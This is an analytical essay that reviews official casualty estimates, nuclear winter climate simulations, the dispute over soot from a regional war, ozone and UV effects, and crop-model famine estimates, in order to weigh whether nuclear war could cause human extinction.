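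According to Stockton's Associated Press report, *Mankind would survive nuclear war*, the panel expected natural ecosystems to recover almost completely within 25 years. It also expected genetic disease caused by radiation to rise by about 2 percent in the next generation and then decline. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, took the findings to mean that humanity would survive, provided that the panel had considered everything relevant.

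That was the closest any of these official studies came to a direct answer about extinction, and the Federation of American Scientists, an independent arms control group, attacked it at once. The federation said the conclusion "proves little", because a single scientist might suggest a mechanism the next day that proved the Academy wrong. In 1982 scientists suggested such a mechanism: smoke from burning cities. The 1975 panel had considered dust and ozone as causes of climate change, but not smoke. By 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment already thought the Academy might have been more alarmist about ozone than recent research would support.

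The federation was right that a list of known effects can't rule out an unknown one. But the Academy's finding was evidence that some people would survive fallout and ozone loss, the global dangers scientists understood in 1975.

### The estimates of 1979 and the 1980s

Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* reports that in the mid-1970s the Senate asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, to check some surprisingly low Defense Department estimates for a limited war. The office found that the estimates rested on unreasonable assumptions.

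In 1979 the office surveyed the government's calculations for an attack that used a large part of either superpower's arsenal against military and economic targets. Estimated deaths ranged from 70 to 160 million in the United States, or 35 to 77 percent of the population, and from roughly 50 to 105 million in the Soviet Union, or 20 to 40 percent. Estimated Soviet losses were lower because more people lived in the countryside and American weapons had smaller yields, which produce less fallout. If an attacker deliberately targeted people, another 20 to 30 million would die on each side.

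Much of the range came from assumptions about shelter and the height of the explosions. The chapter reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* compares estimates from three American agencies. The Defense Department expected 155 to 165 million American deaths if every weapon exploded at ground level and nobody took civil defence measures. The civil defence agency expected 122 million deaths from a similar attack in which only half the weapons exploded at ground level. The arms control agency estimated 105 to 131 million for a similar case.

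All these figures cover only the first 30 days. Millions more might starve or freeze the following winter, but the Office of Technology Assessment said it was impossible to estimate how many. It thought the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those people had tried to calculate.

Few official American estimates from later years are public. One exception is a 1982 briefing for President Reagan, which predicted up to 80 million American losses, according to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*.

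The World Health Organization (WHO) published a report on nuclear war in 1984 and revised it three years later to include new research on fire and climate. The revision, *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987), estimated that 1 percent of the world's 15,000 megatons of nuclear weapons, if used on cities, could kill more people in a few hours than died in the Second World War. It warned that individual fires could merge into "superfires" that killed three to four times as many people as the blast, including people in underground shelters. Burning about a quarter of the combustible material in the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere by more than 10°C. Even a drop of a few degrees could damage harvests in countries that had taken no part in the war.

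A mid-1980s study from the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a nuclear war would kill several hundred million people directly, followed by "the loss of one to four billion lives" in a food and health crisis, according to SLMK (2013), a Swedish physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons. By this estimate, hunger and disease could kill several times as many people as the explosions. Fewer than 5 billion people were alive at the time, so the worst case would have left about one person in ten alive, or several hundred million survivors.

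### Recovery plans

Governments also planned for the survivors. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee recommended fallout shelters in 1957, and by the 1970s both superpowers said they believed that evacuating cities before an attack would save lives. At hearings in the U.S. Congress in 1976, the opening speaker mentioned rumours of a "civil defense gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The speaker also argued that a "bloody, radioactive remnant" run from underground command posts would not count as survival, because American values, society and institutions had to survive too. By that standard, a country could fail to survive a war even if most of its people lived.

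Shelters and evacuation help only if people have something to live on afterwards. Recovery plans therefore assumed that survivors could live on the food, fuel and equipment left from before the war until farms and factories were working again. The Office of Technology Assessment described this as a race to reach "viability", the point at which a country produces at least as much as it consumes and wears out. A country with a year's supply of food and no harvest would run out after 12 months. If its farms could meet half its needs, the supply would last 24 months, and production would have to recover fully within that time.

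The more people survive the attack, the faster they use up the stocks. The office warned that if immediate deaths were at the low end of its range, tens of millions more people might die later because the economy couldn't support them. In *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World* (1975), a satirical story in the Federation of American Scientists' Public Interest Report, prewar studies had shown that 500 megatons would leave too little "survival industry", and then each of the major powers received 5,000. Saving more people from the immediate effects only made things worse for the survivors, who starved.

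The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that ten missiles aimed at oil refineries could destroy 64 percent of American refining capacity or 73 percent of the Soviet Union's. The attack would kill about 5 million Americans or 1 million Soviet citizens. Soviet farming, which barely met the country's needs in peacetime, would probably decline sharply, and factory workers might replace idle tractors. American farming would probably continue, but people in the suburbs might have no way to get to work. But the Soviet government was used to rationing scarce goods and keeping everyone employed, while the American government would face what the office called "a staggering organizational problem".

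Industry was harder to assess because the loss of one essential product could stop undamaged factories, and the economic models of the day couldn't show how far substitutes would help. Experts also disagreed about who would run the recovery. Central planners would lack the time and information to plan, but if the government left recovery to individual initiative, it was unclear who would feed the refugees or what people would use for money. The office declined to predict whether either country would recover in time, and said that nobody knew how to estimate the chance that industrial civilisation would collapse in the areas attacked.

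If recovery failed, people in the warring countries would face years of hunger and falling production. That would be a disaster for them, but it would not cause human extinction unless the same failure happened everywhere, including in countries that were not bombed and on farms that need little fuel.

### Why the totals are not an upper limit

| Study | Attack | Deaths | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
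| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1958 | 2,186 megatons on the United States; 805 bombers and 46 missiles against the communist bloc | 50 million Americans; 196 million in the bloc within 30 days | Countries outside the war; climate |
| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 | SIOP-62, full force | 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese, 2.6 million Polish | Fire; Soviet retaliation; most other countries |
| Joint Chiefs, spring 1961, as Ellsberg recalled | US general war plan | About 600 million within six months | Fire; Soviet retaliation; famine |
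| National Academy of Sciences, 1975 | 10,000 megatons | No total; expected humanity to survive | Smoke; the countries under attack |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | Large part of either superpower's arsenal | 70–160 million Americans; 20–40% of Soviet citizens | Fire; famine; anything after 30 days |
| National Academy of Sciences, mid-1980s | "Large-scale" war | Several hundred million directly; 1–4 billion from hunger and disease | Includes famine |
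| WHO, 1987 | Scenarios from one city to a limited war in Europe | Fires could kill 3–4 times as many as blast | Warns of cooling and famine |

None of these studies found that a war would cause extinction, but most of them covered too little of the world's population to be able to find it. The 1958 report counted deaths only among the 1.13 billion people of the United States and the communist bloc, which left out more than 60 percent of humanity. The 1979 totals covered only two countries, with about a ninth of the world's people.

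Omitting cooling and famine matters more for extinction than omitting fire. Fire would add deaths mainly in the countries under attack, and the Joint Chiefs already expected half the Soviet population to die, so including it could at most have doubled that figure. Cooling and famine could also kill people in countries that no war plan targeted. The Academy's 1975 panel was the only one of these bodies to concentrate on those people, and it did so before anyone had calculated the effects of the smoke.

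## Climate simulations of nuclear winter

In 1982 the environmental journal *Ambio* asked Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, to study how a nuclear war would affect the air. According to Martin's 1988 history, Crutzen and his colleague John Birks first modeled the ozone layer and found no significant loss from the smaller warheads of the day. They then happened to think of the smoke from burning cities, and quick calculations showed that it could absorb a large fraction of sunlight.

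Another group had already observed the effects of a similar haze on Mars. When the American spacecraft Mariner 9 arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the whole planet. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the magazine *Parade*, recalled that the dust had warmed the upper air and cooled the ground. He and his colleagues used what they learned to calculate the cooling after volcanic eruptions on Earth, and then turned to nuclear war. One of them, Richard Turco, coined the term "nuclear winter".

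### How burning cities could cool the planet

The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites paper, cloth and timber kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires as it wrecks buildings. But the blast can also blow out flames that the flash has just lit, or leave rubble that smoulders and flares up later. Nobody understands well how these effects balance. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes this uncertainty and many others.

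How a fire spreads and how high its smoke rises depend on how much there is to burn. In a densely built city, many separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in air from every side and sends it up in a column. Where fuel is sparse, the fire is more likely to move with the wind as a long front, and its smoke stays lower.

Only a few percent of the burned material becomes smoke, and only part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly. Much of the rest is organic carbon, which absorbs less.

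How long the smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. As with fallout, rain soon clears it from the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 km of the atmosphere, but soot in the stratosphere can stay up for years. Sunlight can also push soot up into the stratosphere by warming the particles, which heat the surrounding air so that it rises and carries them with it.

High winds then spread the soot around the globe. It absorbs sunlight that would have warmed the ground, while much of the ground's heat still escapes to space, so the land cools quickly. The oceans cool more slowly because they store so much heat, and once cooled they can keep temperatures low long after the soot has gone.

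### A soot budget

The amount of smoke equals the area burned, times the fuel burned per unit of area, times the share of that fuel that rises as smoke. Sagan gave these inputs for his group's main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, his longer 1983 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The table shows the resulting smoke in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. Ten grams of fuel per square centimetre is 100,000 tonnes per square kilometre.

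| | Area burned | Fuel burned per cm² | Total fuel | Share rising as smoke | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cities | 12,000 km² | 10 g | 1,200 Tg | 1.1% | 13 Tg |
| Suburbs | 230,000 km² | 1.5 g | 3,450 Tg | 3.6% | 124 Tg |
| Total | 242,000 km² | | 4,650 Tg | | 137 Tg |

Nine-tenths of the smoke comes from the suburbs, so the result depends mainly on whether fires would spread through areas with relatively little fuel. The total amount of smoke is close to 100 Tg, Sagan's rough threshold for severe climate effects.

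Small errors at each step multiply, and together they can make the final estimate wrong by a factor of ten. If all three inputs are 30 percent lower, the total is 137 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 47 Tg. If all three are 30 percent higher, it is about 300 Tg. Two later steps can only reduce these totals. If rain removes half the smoke before it reaches the stratosphere, and half of what remains is organic carbon, the range for black carbon is about 12 to 75 Tg.

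Sagan's group also modelled a war of only 100 megatons, in which 1,000 small warheads set fire to the centres of 100 cities, and found that it would cause almost as much cold and darkness as the 5,000-megaton war. Each warhead had a yield of 0.1 megatons and would flatten about 33 km². If each also burned the area it flattened, with 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre, the fires would consume about 3,300 Tg of fuel in total. The group assumed that 3.3 percent of this would rise as smoke, which gives 110 Tg. In the 5,000-megaton scenario they had used 1.1 percent for inner cities, and at that rate the small war would produce only 37 Tg. Martin also objected to the targets, arguing that the scenario needed a great many cities of just the right size and that any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few.

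The same inputs give a rough estimate of how much smoke a large war could produce now. Suppose that two countries explode 2,000 warheads averaging 0.2 megatons, that half of them hit cities, and that each of these sets fire to the 53 km² it flattens. The fires would produce about 29 Tg of smoke with the suburban inputs and 58 Tg with the inner-city inputs, or 175 Tg with the inner-city inputs if 3.3 percent of the fuel becomes smoke. Although modern arsenals are much smaller than those of 1983, this range still includes amounts that could badly disrupt the climate.

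### The first simulations

*Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), the scientific paper behind Sagan's two articles, modelled several dozen wars. In many of those that involved several thousand megatons, dust and smoke encircled the Earth within one to two weeks, daylight fell to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures dropped to between −15°C and −25°C. In the 5,000-megaton case, Sagan wrote, the land stayed below freezing for months even if the war took place in summer. A more severe 10,000-megaton case cut average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere to 0.1 percent of normal, too little for any photosynthesis. Even a 3,000-megaton attack on missile silos and other military targets, assumed to start no fires, raised enough dust to cool the land by roughly as much as an ice age does.

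For comparison, the 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora cooled the world by about 1°C, and frosts the following summer ruined harvests in Europe and America.

The calculations were one-dimensional. They followed smoke and heat vertically through a single column of air and treated land and ocean separately, so they left out the winds that would carry warmth from the oceans to the land. The group estimated that this warmth would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent along coasts. Martin pointed out that most readers looked at the dramatic figures for land and missed this qualification. By 1990, Turco, Toon and colleagues described their original numbers as first-order estimates in *Climate and Smoke*.

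Researchers soon built three-dimensional models that included winds and oceans. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) reported milder cooling, for which they thought "nuclear autumn" was a better name. They also concluded that the global apocalypse of the original hypothesis had become extremely improbable. Both had been important in the early research, and they did not accept that they had rejected its basic points, since even a mild nuclear winter could ruin harvests. Sagan, who was less ready to retreat, said in a 1985 talk that most estimates for a large midsummer war still put the cooling over land at about 10 to 25°C.

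### The extinction claims of 1983

In the climate scientists' own paper, Turco and colleagues wrote that cold, darkness and radioactivity could together pose "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species", but they did not predict extinction. The stronger claim came from about 40 biologists who met in April 1983 to consider the climate results. *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich, Harwell and colleagues, 1983) reported their view that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded".

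They were more definite about the north, where they thought "eventually there might be no human survivors". They also expected almost any realistic war between the superpowers to cause an extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Sagan, one of the biologists' co-authors, told readers of *Parade* that there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species".

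The biologists based this conclusion on the combined effects of several hazards. Survivors would face cold, darkness, radiation, the collapse of farming and, once the smoke cleared, more ultraviolet light. Some of these hazards might make others worse. In Sagan's example, birds would die but many of the insects they eat would survive. Insects that carry disease would then multiply when radiation had already weakened people's immune systems.

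Martin criticized Ehrlich's group for using the severe 10,000-megaton war as its reference case and for applying temperatures calculated for land to the whole globe. He also pointed out that the group never explained how the last people would die, or considered places that might escape the worst, such as Tasmania. The possibility of human extinction appeared only in the summary and conclusion of their paper, not in the body.

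"Cannot be excluded" is also a weak claim. It would be true whether the chance was one in three or one in a million, and the group did not give a probability. Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, defended the wording as "properly cautious" because the biologists had never said that extinction was guaranteed. He also cited an estimate that wild plants and animals could feed about 50 million people if agriculture disappeared. That estimate left out every other effect of the war, but it shows that even the complete loss of farming might leave humanity far from extinction.

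The dispute reflected a disagreement about the burden of proof. Martin observed that proponents thought it enough to show that the worst case might happen, while critics wanted to know the most likely outcome. Sagan compared nuclear war to firing a revolver at one's own head without knowing how many of its six chambers were loaded. Like Schell's argument, the comparison is about how much caution a possible extinction calls for, not how likely it is.

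### Martin against Pittock

The sharpest exchange about extinction appeared in the newsletter of Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, an Australian group. In May 1984 Martin wrote that nuclear winter would probably bring a few months of darkness and cold, mainly to the northern middle latitudes. He thought it might kill several hundred million people beyond those killed by blast, heat and radiation, but he saw "little basis for beliefs in nuclear extinction". He doubted that countries nearer the equator, such as India, would suffer significantly. He complained that nobody had studied how people might adapt, for example by moving to the milder coasts or eating grain instead of feeding it to cattle.

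Barrie Pittock, an Australian atmospheric scientist, replied in September 1984 with *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (Pittock, 1984). He thought that smoke would reach the tropics within weeks and probably cause months of freezing temperatures there, where people and wildlife were least able to cope with them. He argued that the coasts would be no refuge, because the contrast between cold land and warm sea would cause violent storms. He also argued that changing diets would not help much, because nobody had stored enough grain to feed a couple of billion people for a year or two.

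Pittock accepted that the 5,000-megaton scenario might be too large by a factor of two, but he thought that 2,000 megatons would have much the same initial effects and that these could last for years rather than months. He also cited a study from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, which found that earlier estimates of fallout were about five times too low and that attacks on nuclear power stations could raise long-term fallout by another factor of ten. Multiplying Martin's average dose of 0.02 sieverts for a 4,000-megaton war by both factors gives about 1 sievert. Spread over decades, that dose would cause a huge number of cancers but would not kill most of the people exposed.

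Neither Pittock nor Martin claimed that extinction was certain or impossible. Pittock mainly argued that even the possibility of extinction made relying on nuclear weapons unacceptable, and he accused Martin of bending the evidence to suit his views about what motivates people. Martin thought that a peace movement that relied on extinction would lose its case if scientists later found the danger to be smaller. He thought it safer to argue from the many millions of deaths that nobody disputed.

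### Modern climate models

Research on nuclear winter faded after the Cold War. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), concern about the growing arsenals of India and Pakistan revived it in the 2000s, though government interest remained low.

In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007), Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov simulated the effects of 150 Tg of soot from a war between the United States and Russia. In the simulation, the global average temperature fell by 7 to 8°C and stayed there for years. After a decade it was still about 4°C below normal. By comparison, the world was roughly 5°C colder than it is now at the depth of the last ice age, and that cooling took thousands of years. Even so, Oman later thought that such a war was very unlikely to kill everyone.

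In 2019, Joshua Coupe, Charles Bardeen, Robock and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg experiment with a more detailed model, in which soot particles could grow and so fell out of the atmosphere sooner. The cooling in the first few years was still greater than in the older simulation, and summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

These results support Pittock on duration. The early models put most of the smoke in the troposphere, where rain could remove it. In the modern models, the soot heats up, rises far into the stratosphere and stays there for years.

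Both simulations begin with 150 Tg of soot already high in the atmosphere, and the two models give similar results for how that much soot would affect the climate. Because the simulations leave out the fires, they can't show whether a war would put that much soot there.

### The dispute over a regional war

The most detailed work on the fires concerns a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. In 2007, Robock and his colleagues assumed that this would put 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere, from which it would rise into the stratosphere. In their simulation, the world cooled by about 1.25°C for several years.

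In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos published *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, which modeled the process from the fireball to the global climate. When they put 5 Tg of soot directly into the upper troposphere, they got much the same cooling as Robock. When they simulated the fires as well, these produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than Robock had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

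Robock, Owen Toon and Bardeen replied that the Los Alamos group had not simulated a firestorm. The group had modelled its fire on a suburban part of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than the crowded centre of an Indian or Pakistani city, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, though a real city would burn for hours. Reisner's group answered that very little soot reached the stratosphere even in further simulations it had run with far more fuel.

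In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore simulated the smoke plumes from individual fires in the same war and fed the results into a global climate model. They found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel. When fuel was sparse, most of the smoke stayed low and soon washed out, but smoke from dense fuel reached the stratosphere and cooled the planet for several years, although for less time than Robock's group had found.

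Both sides therefore seem partly right, and the argument shifts to the more practical question of how much burnable material particular cities contain. Even in the worst case, 5 Tg of soot is far too little to threaten the species. The dispute matters for extinction because soot estimates for a war between the United States and Russia depend on the same steps. If most city fires behave like those in the Los Alamos simulations, the 150 Tg estimate for that war could also be much too high. But it might not be, because the war would involve more powerful weapons and larger fires, which can push smoke higher.

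### The National Academies' review

The US Congress asked for an independent review of the whole subject in a defence law for 2021. The National Academies committee that did the review suggested four scenarios for future research, all in the Northern Hemisphere: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. The committee assumed that countries would use about half their stockpiles and keep the rest to deter others. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, an assumption the committee said no longer reflected the world's stockpiles.

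The committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect its four scenarios to particular outcomes. Congress had also excluded radioactive fallout from the committee's task. So the review gives no estimate of temperatures after a 2,000-warhead war or of the probability of extinction.

The National Academies committee considered simulations of the climate system relatively robust, but had much less confidence in current knowledge of fires and their smoke, or of how ecosystems and societies would respond. Uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the effects on society. The committee didn't know, for instance, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, how much smoke rain would remove, or whether firefighters could help. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already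 do for global warming.

The dispute between Los Alamos and Robock's group fits that ranking of the uncertainties. They agreed about the effects of 5 Tg of soot in the upper atmosphere but disagreed about whether the soot would stay there.

### Ultraviolet light after the soot

Soot in the stratosphere also destroys ozone by heating the air and changing its chemistry. Crutzen and Birks had found that smaller warheads posed little danger to the ozone layer, but they considered only the gases from the explosions. Later models that included the heating from soot showed very large losses. In a 2021 simulation by Bardeen and colleagues, 150 Tg of soot eventually removed about three-quarters of the world's ozone.

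Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, used this and other existing simulations to work out how much ultraviolet light would reach people, concentrating on UV-B, which causes most sunburn. After a war that produced 150 Tg of soot, UV-B at ground level first falls by about 90 percent because the soot blocks sunlight. The soot then clears faster than the ozone recovers, and by the eighth and ninth years UV-B is about 40 percent above normal. In the tropics the UV index, a standard measure of sunburn risk, at times exceeds 35, while the World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme.

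Five Tg of soot blocks too little sunlight to offset the loss of ozone, so UV-B rises almost at once. A 2025 study by Simchan Yook and colleagues, which included chlorine and bromine from burning cities, found that this smaller war could destroy about 40 percent of the world's ozone, nearly twice as much as in earlier models. Xu's group calculated that the smaller war would cause up to 75,000 additional skin cancer deaths over the following century. The larger war would prevent about 8,500 such deaths in the first 15 years because of the long initial darkness.

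These numbers are based on the population of the year 2000 and assume that nobody dies from the war or hunger and nobody changes how much time they spend outdoors. They are useful only for comparing causes of death, and skin cancer would clearly be a minor one after a nuclear war. People could also protect themselves with clothing. The effect of the extra ultraviolet light on crops and wild plants could matter more, because the light would increase just as farming began to recover from the cold, but nobody has measured that effect.

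### What the peak arsenals would have added

Modern simulations of a full-scale war use present-day arsenals. There were nearly six times as many warheads in 1986, but there are two reasons to doubt that a war then would have been six times as bad.

The number of cities limits how much smoke a nuclear war could produce. In 1983, when the superpowers had more than 50,000 weapons, Sagan counted fewer than 3,000 cities with more than 100,000 people. Once a city has burned, another warhead adds little smoke. If all 3 million km² of the world's urban land burned, Sagan's suburban values for fuel and smoke would give a total of about 1,600 Tg, around 11 times as much as in the 150 Tg simulations. This is a very generous upper limit, and no war plan came anywhere near it.

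The other reason is that each additional layer of soot absorbs less sunlight than the one above it, because it receives only the light that the layers above have let through. If each layer absorbs 70 percent of the light that reaches it, the first removes 70 percent of the sunlight, the second another 21 percent and the third only about 6 percent. Robock's group found a similar pattern in 2007, when tripling the soot in their simulations from 50 to 150 Tg only about doubled the cooling.

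Because the cooling saturates, a drop in daylight from 9 percent to 2.7 percent of normal cools the ground only a little more. It could still kill crops that might otherwise have survived, because many plants can barely sustain themselves at a few percent of normal daylight.

Extra soot would also make the darkness last longer. If the soot in the stratosphere halves every three years, twice as much soot takes three more years to thin to the same level, and four times as much takes six more. The real difference would be smaller, because particles in a denser cloud collide more often, clump together and fall sooner. A war at the peak of the arsenals would therefore probably have caused a somewhat colder and longer winter than modern simulations show, but not one several times as severe.

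The danger from smoke may also have begun earlier than the warhead counts suggest. Pittock, citing Sagan, thought that the superpowers could probably have caused a global climatic disaster as early as the mid-1950s. The United States alone could have burned most cities in the communist bloc with its 1960 arsenal and war plan.

### The asteroid comparison

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly 10 km across struck what is now Mexico and sent up dust, soot and other particles that blocked the sun, a more extreme case than those in the simulations. Ehrlich's group had the resulting extinction in mind when it predicted an equal or greater one after a nuclear war.

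In 2017, Bardeen and colleagues simulated the Chicxulub asteroid impact with 15,000 Tg of soot, an estimate based on soot in rocks from that time. This is 100 times as much as in the 150 Tg nuclear war and about nine times as much as if all the world's urban land burned. In the simulation, little or no sunlight reached the ground for more than a year, and photosynthesis stopped. The continents cooled by as much as 28°C and the oceans by as much as 11°C. Xu and colleagues cite a model in which UV-B later rose to about 1.5 times its normal level after the impact, only a little more than the 1.4 times they found for the 150 Tg war.

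About three-quarters of all species died out with the dinosaurs, so the biologists' prediction of an equal disaster from almost any superpower war now looks badly exaggerated. The ancestors of today's mammals, birds and crocodiles survived even though plants stopped growing for longer than in any modern simulation of nuclear war. The comparison is less reassuring for people because hardly any land animals heavier than about 25 kg survived. Large animals need more food and breed more slowly. But people can store grain, light fires and fish from boats.

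## Crop models and Southern Hemisphere refuges

Most people who died in a severe nuclear winter would die of hunger, many of them in countries that had not been bombed. To estimate how many would starve, researchers have to work out how much food the world could still produce and who would get it.

### From soot to starvation

The best-known estimate comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia of Rutgers University with Robock, Bardeen, Toon and others. They modeled six amounts of soot in the stratosphere. The first five, from 5 to 47 Tg, represent wars between India and Pakistan. The sixth is the disputed figure of 150 Tg for a war in which Russia fights the United States and its allies.

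Xia's group fed the simulated temperature, rainfall and sunlight after each war into a crop model, which calculated the growth of maize, rice, soybeans, spring wheat and grass. With 5 Tg of soot, calories from the four crops fell by an average of 7 percent over the first five years, which would be the largest drop since records began in 1961. With 150 Tg, cropland cooled by up to 14.8°C, and the crops produced about 90 percent fewer calories than normal three to four years after the war. In a separate model of sea fishing, fish did better than crops because the oceans cool slowly, but wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 percent of the calories people eat.

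The researchers then used these results to estimate each country's food supply. They averaged the country's losses of the four crops, weighted by calories, and assumed that its other crops, such as potatoes and fruit, declined by the same proportion. Meat and milk declined with the grass and grain that animals eat. The researchers tested three livestock policies: farmers could keep their herds as usual, give them up after the first year, or feed them half of their usual grain and leave the other half for people. The third policy saved the most lives.

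The death toll also depends heavily on two assumptions, that people eat all stored food in the first year and that international food trade stops completely. From the second year, people have only the food their own country can produce. A country that grows 3 million tonnes of wheat and normally uses 4 million would keep only three-quarters of its supply, even before any loss from the cold, while an exporter would keep the grain it normally sells.

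Finally, the group imagined that each country gave 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it could and nothing to the rest, who would starve by the end of the second year. The table gives the results for the third livestock policy and the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010.

| Soot | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 | Still fed |
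|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 5.8 billion |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

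Crop models are the source of the often-quoted figures of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

### How much of the famine comes from lost trade

In the smaller wars, the end of trade does more harm than the cold. Xia's group calculated that if trade stopped in a normal year, with no war and no soot, countries could feed only 94.8 percent of their people. The other 5.2 percent is about 350 million people, more than the 255 million who starve in the 5 Tg case. (The war's toll is lower because people eat some of the animals' grain.)

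Even with 47 Tg of soot, the world would produce enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food equally between countries. The 2.5 billion deaths projected in that case therefore depend on governments stopping food exports.

Sharing food could not prevent mass starvation after the largest war. Food supplies in the United States, Russia and China would fall by about 99 percent, and the world's total by 77 percent. By the same figures, perfect sharing would feed perhaps 30 percent of humanity instead of about 20 percent.

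### How many people would be left

In the 150 Tg case, about 1.4 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year. The same share of today's population would be about 1.7 billion. Direct deaths would not lower that number by much, because most of them would occur in countries where nearly everyone would otherwise starve.

The count stops at the end of the second year, before crop output reaches its lowest point. But even if the food supply halved from there, it would still feed nearly 700 million people. If a war between the United States and Russia produced only 27 to 47 Tg of soot, as some critics of the 150 Tg figure might expect, hunger would kill roughly 1.4 to 2.5 billion people.

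The group also left out new crop varieties, greenhouses and foods that need little light, which could lower the toll. It left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light, sudden killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects, which could raise it. It ran only one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, with a single simulation for each war above 5 Tg. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* calls for other modellers to try to reproduce the climate results.

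A later study produced a similar result for one crop. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, estimated that the world's maize harvest would fall by 7 percent with 5 Tg of soot and by 80 percent with 150 Tg, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Xia and Bardeen were co-authors, so this is not a fully independent check.

### The islands that could feed themselves

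In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the people would still have food after the 150 Tg war, but Australia could feed its whole population. Its farmers grow mostly wheat, and spring wheat grew well there in the simulation because it suits cooler weather. However, the model used spring wheat to represent all wheat, which makes this result less certain.

In 2022 the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson looked for other refuges of this kind. They found how many kilocalories each of 38 island nations produced per person per day in normal times. They reduced these amounts by the percentages from an earlier version of Xia's study and eliminated every country left with less than 2,200 kilocalories, roughly what a person needs to avoid losing weight.

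Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu passed in the 150 Tg case. The table gives the preprint's figures for them and for three countries that passed only in milder cases. Peer review changed some of the numbers slightly, but the same five countries came out best.

| Country | Normal output (kcal per person per day) | Output with 150 Tg of soot | Extra people it could feed |
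|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 | −145,000 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | −44 million |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | −61 million |

The threshold matters for the borderline cases. At the 1,911 kilocalories that Xia's group used, Mauritius would pass and Indonesia would fall 3 percent short. The top two countries would pass at any reasonable threshold.

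About 32 million people lived in the five successful countries in 2020. If they survived and everyone else died, the death toll would be about 99.6 percent. With their surplus food, these countries could support around 120 million people. Boyd and Wilson concluded that nuclear winter was unlikely to cause human extinction through its direct effects.

Their screening uses Xia's crop losses, so it is not separate evidence about the climate. Neither group simulated more than 150 Tg of soot, so their results don't establish how a war fought with peak Cold War arsenals would have affected Australian wheat. But Australia's output could fall by another three-quarters and still provide each Australian with more than 2,200 kilocalories a day.

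### What New Zealanders expected in the 1980s

New Zealanders had asked whether they would survive a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere before anyone predicted a nuclear winter. In March 1982, a study group advising the country's Commission for the Future thought that most New Zealanders would probably live (Preddey, Kjellström and colleagues, 1982, *Future Contingencies 4. Nuclear Disaster*). The group described the country as remote, relatively self-sufficient and strategically insignificant. It considered fallout unlikely to be the main problem and expected the loss of trading partners to do the most damage.

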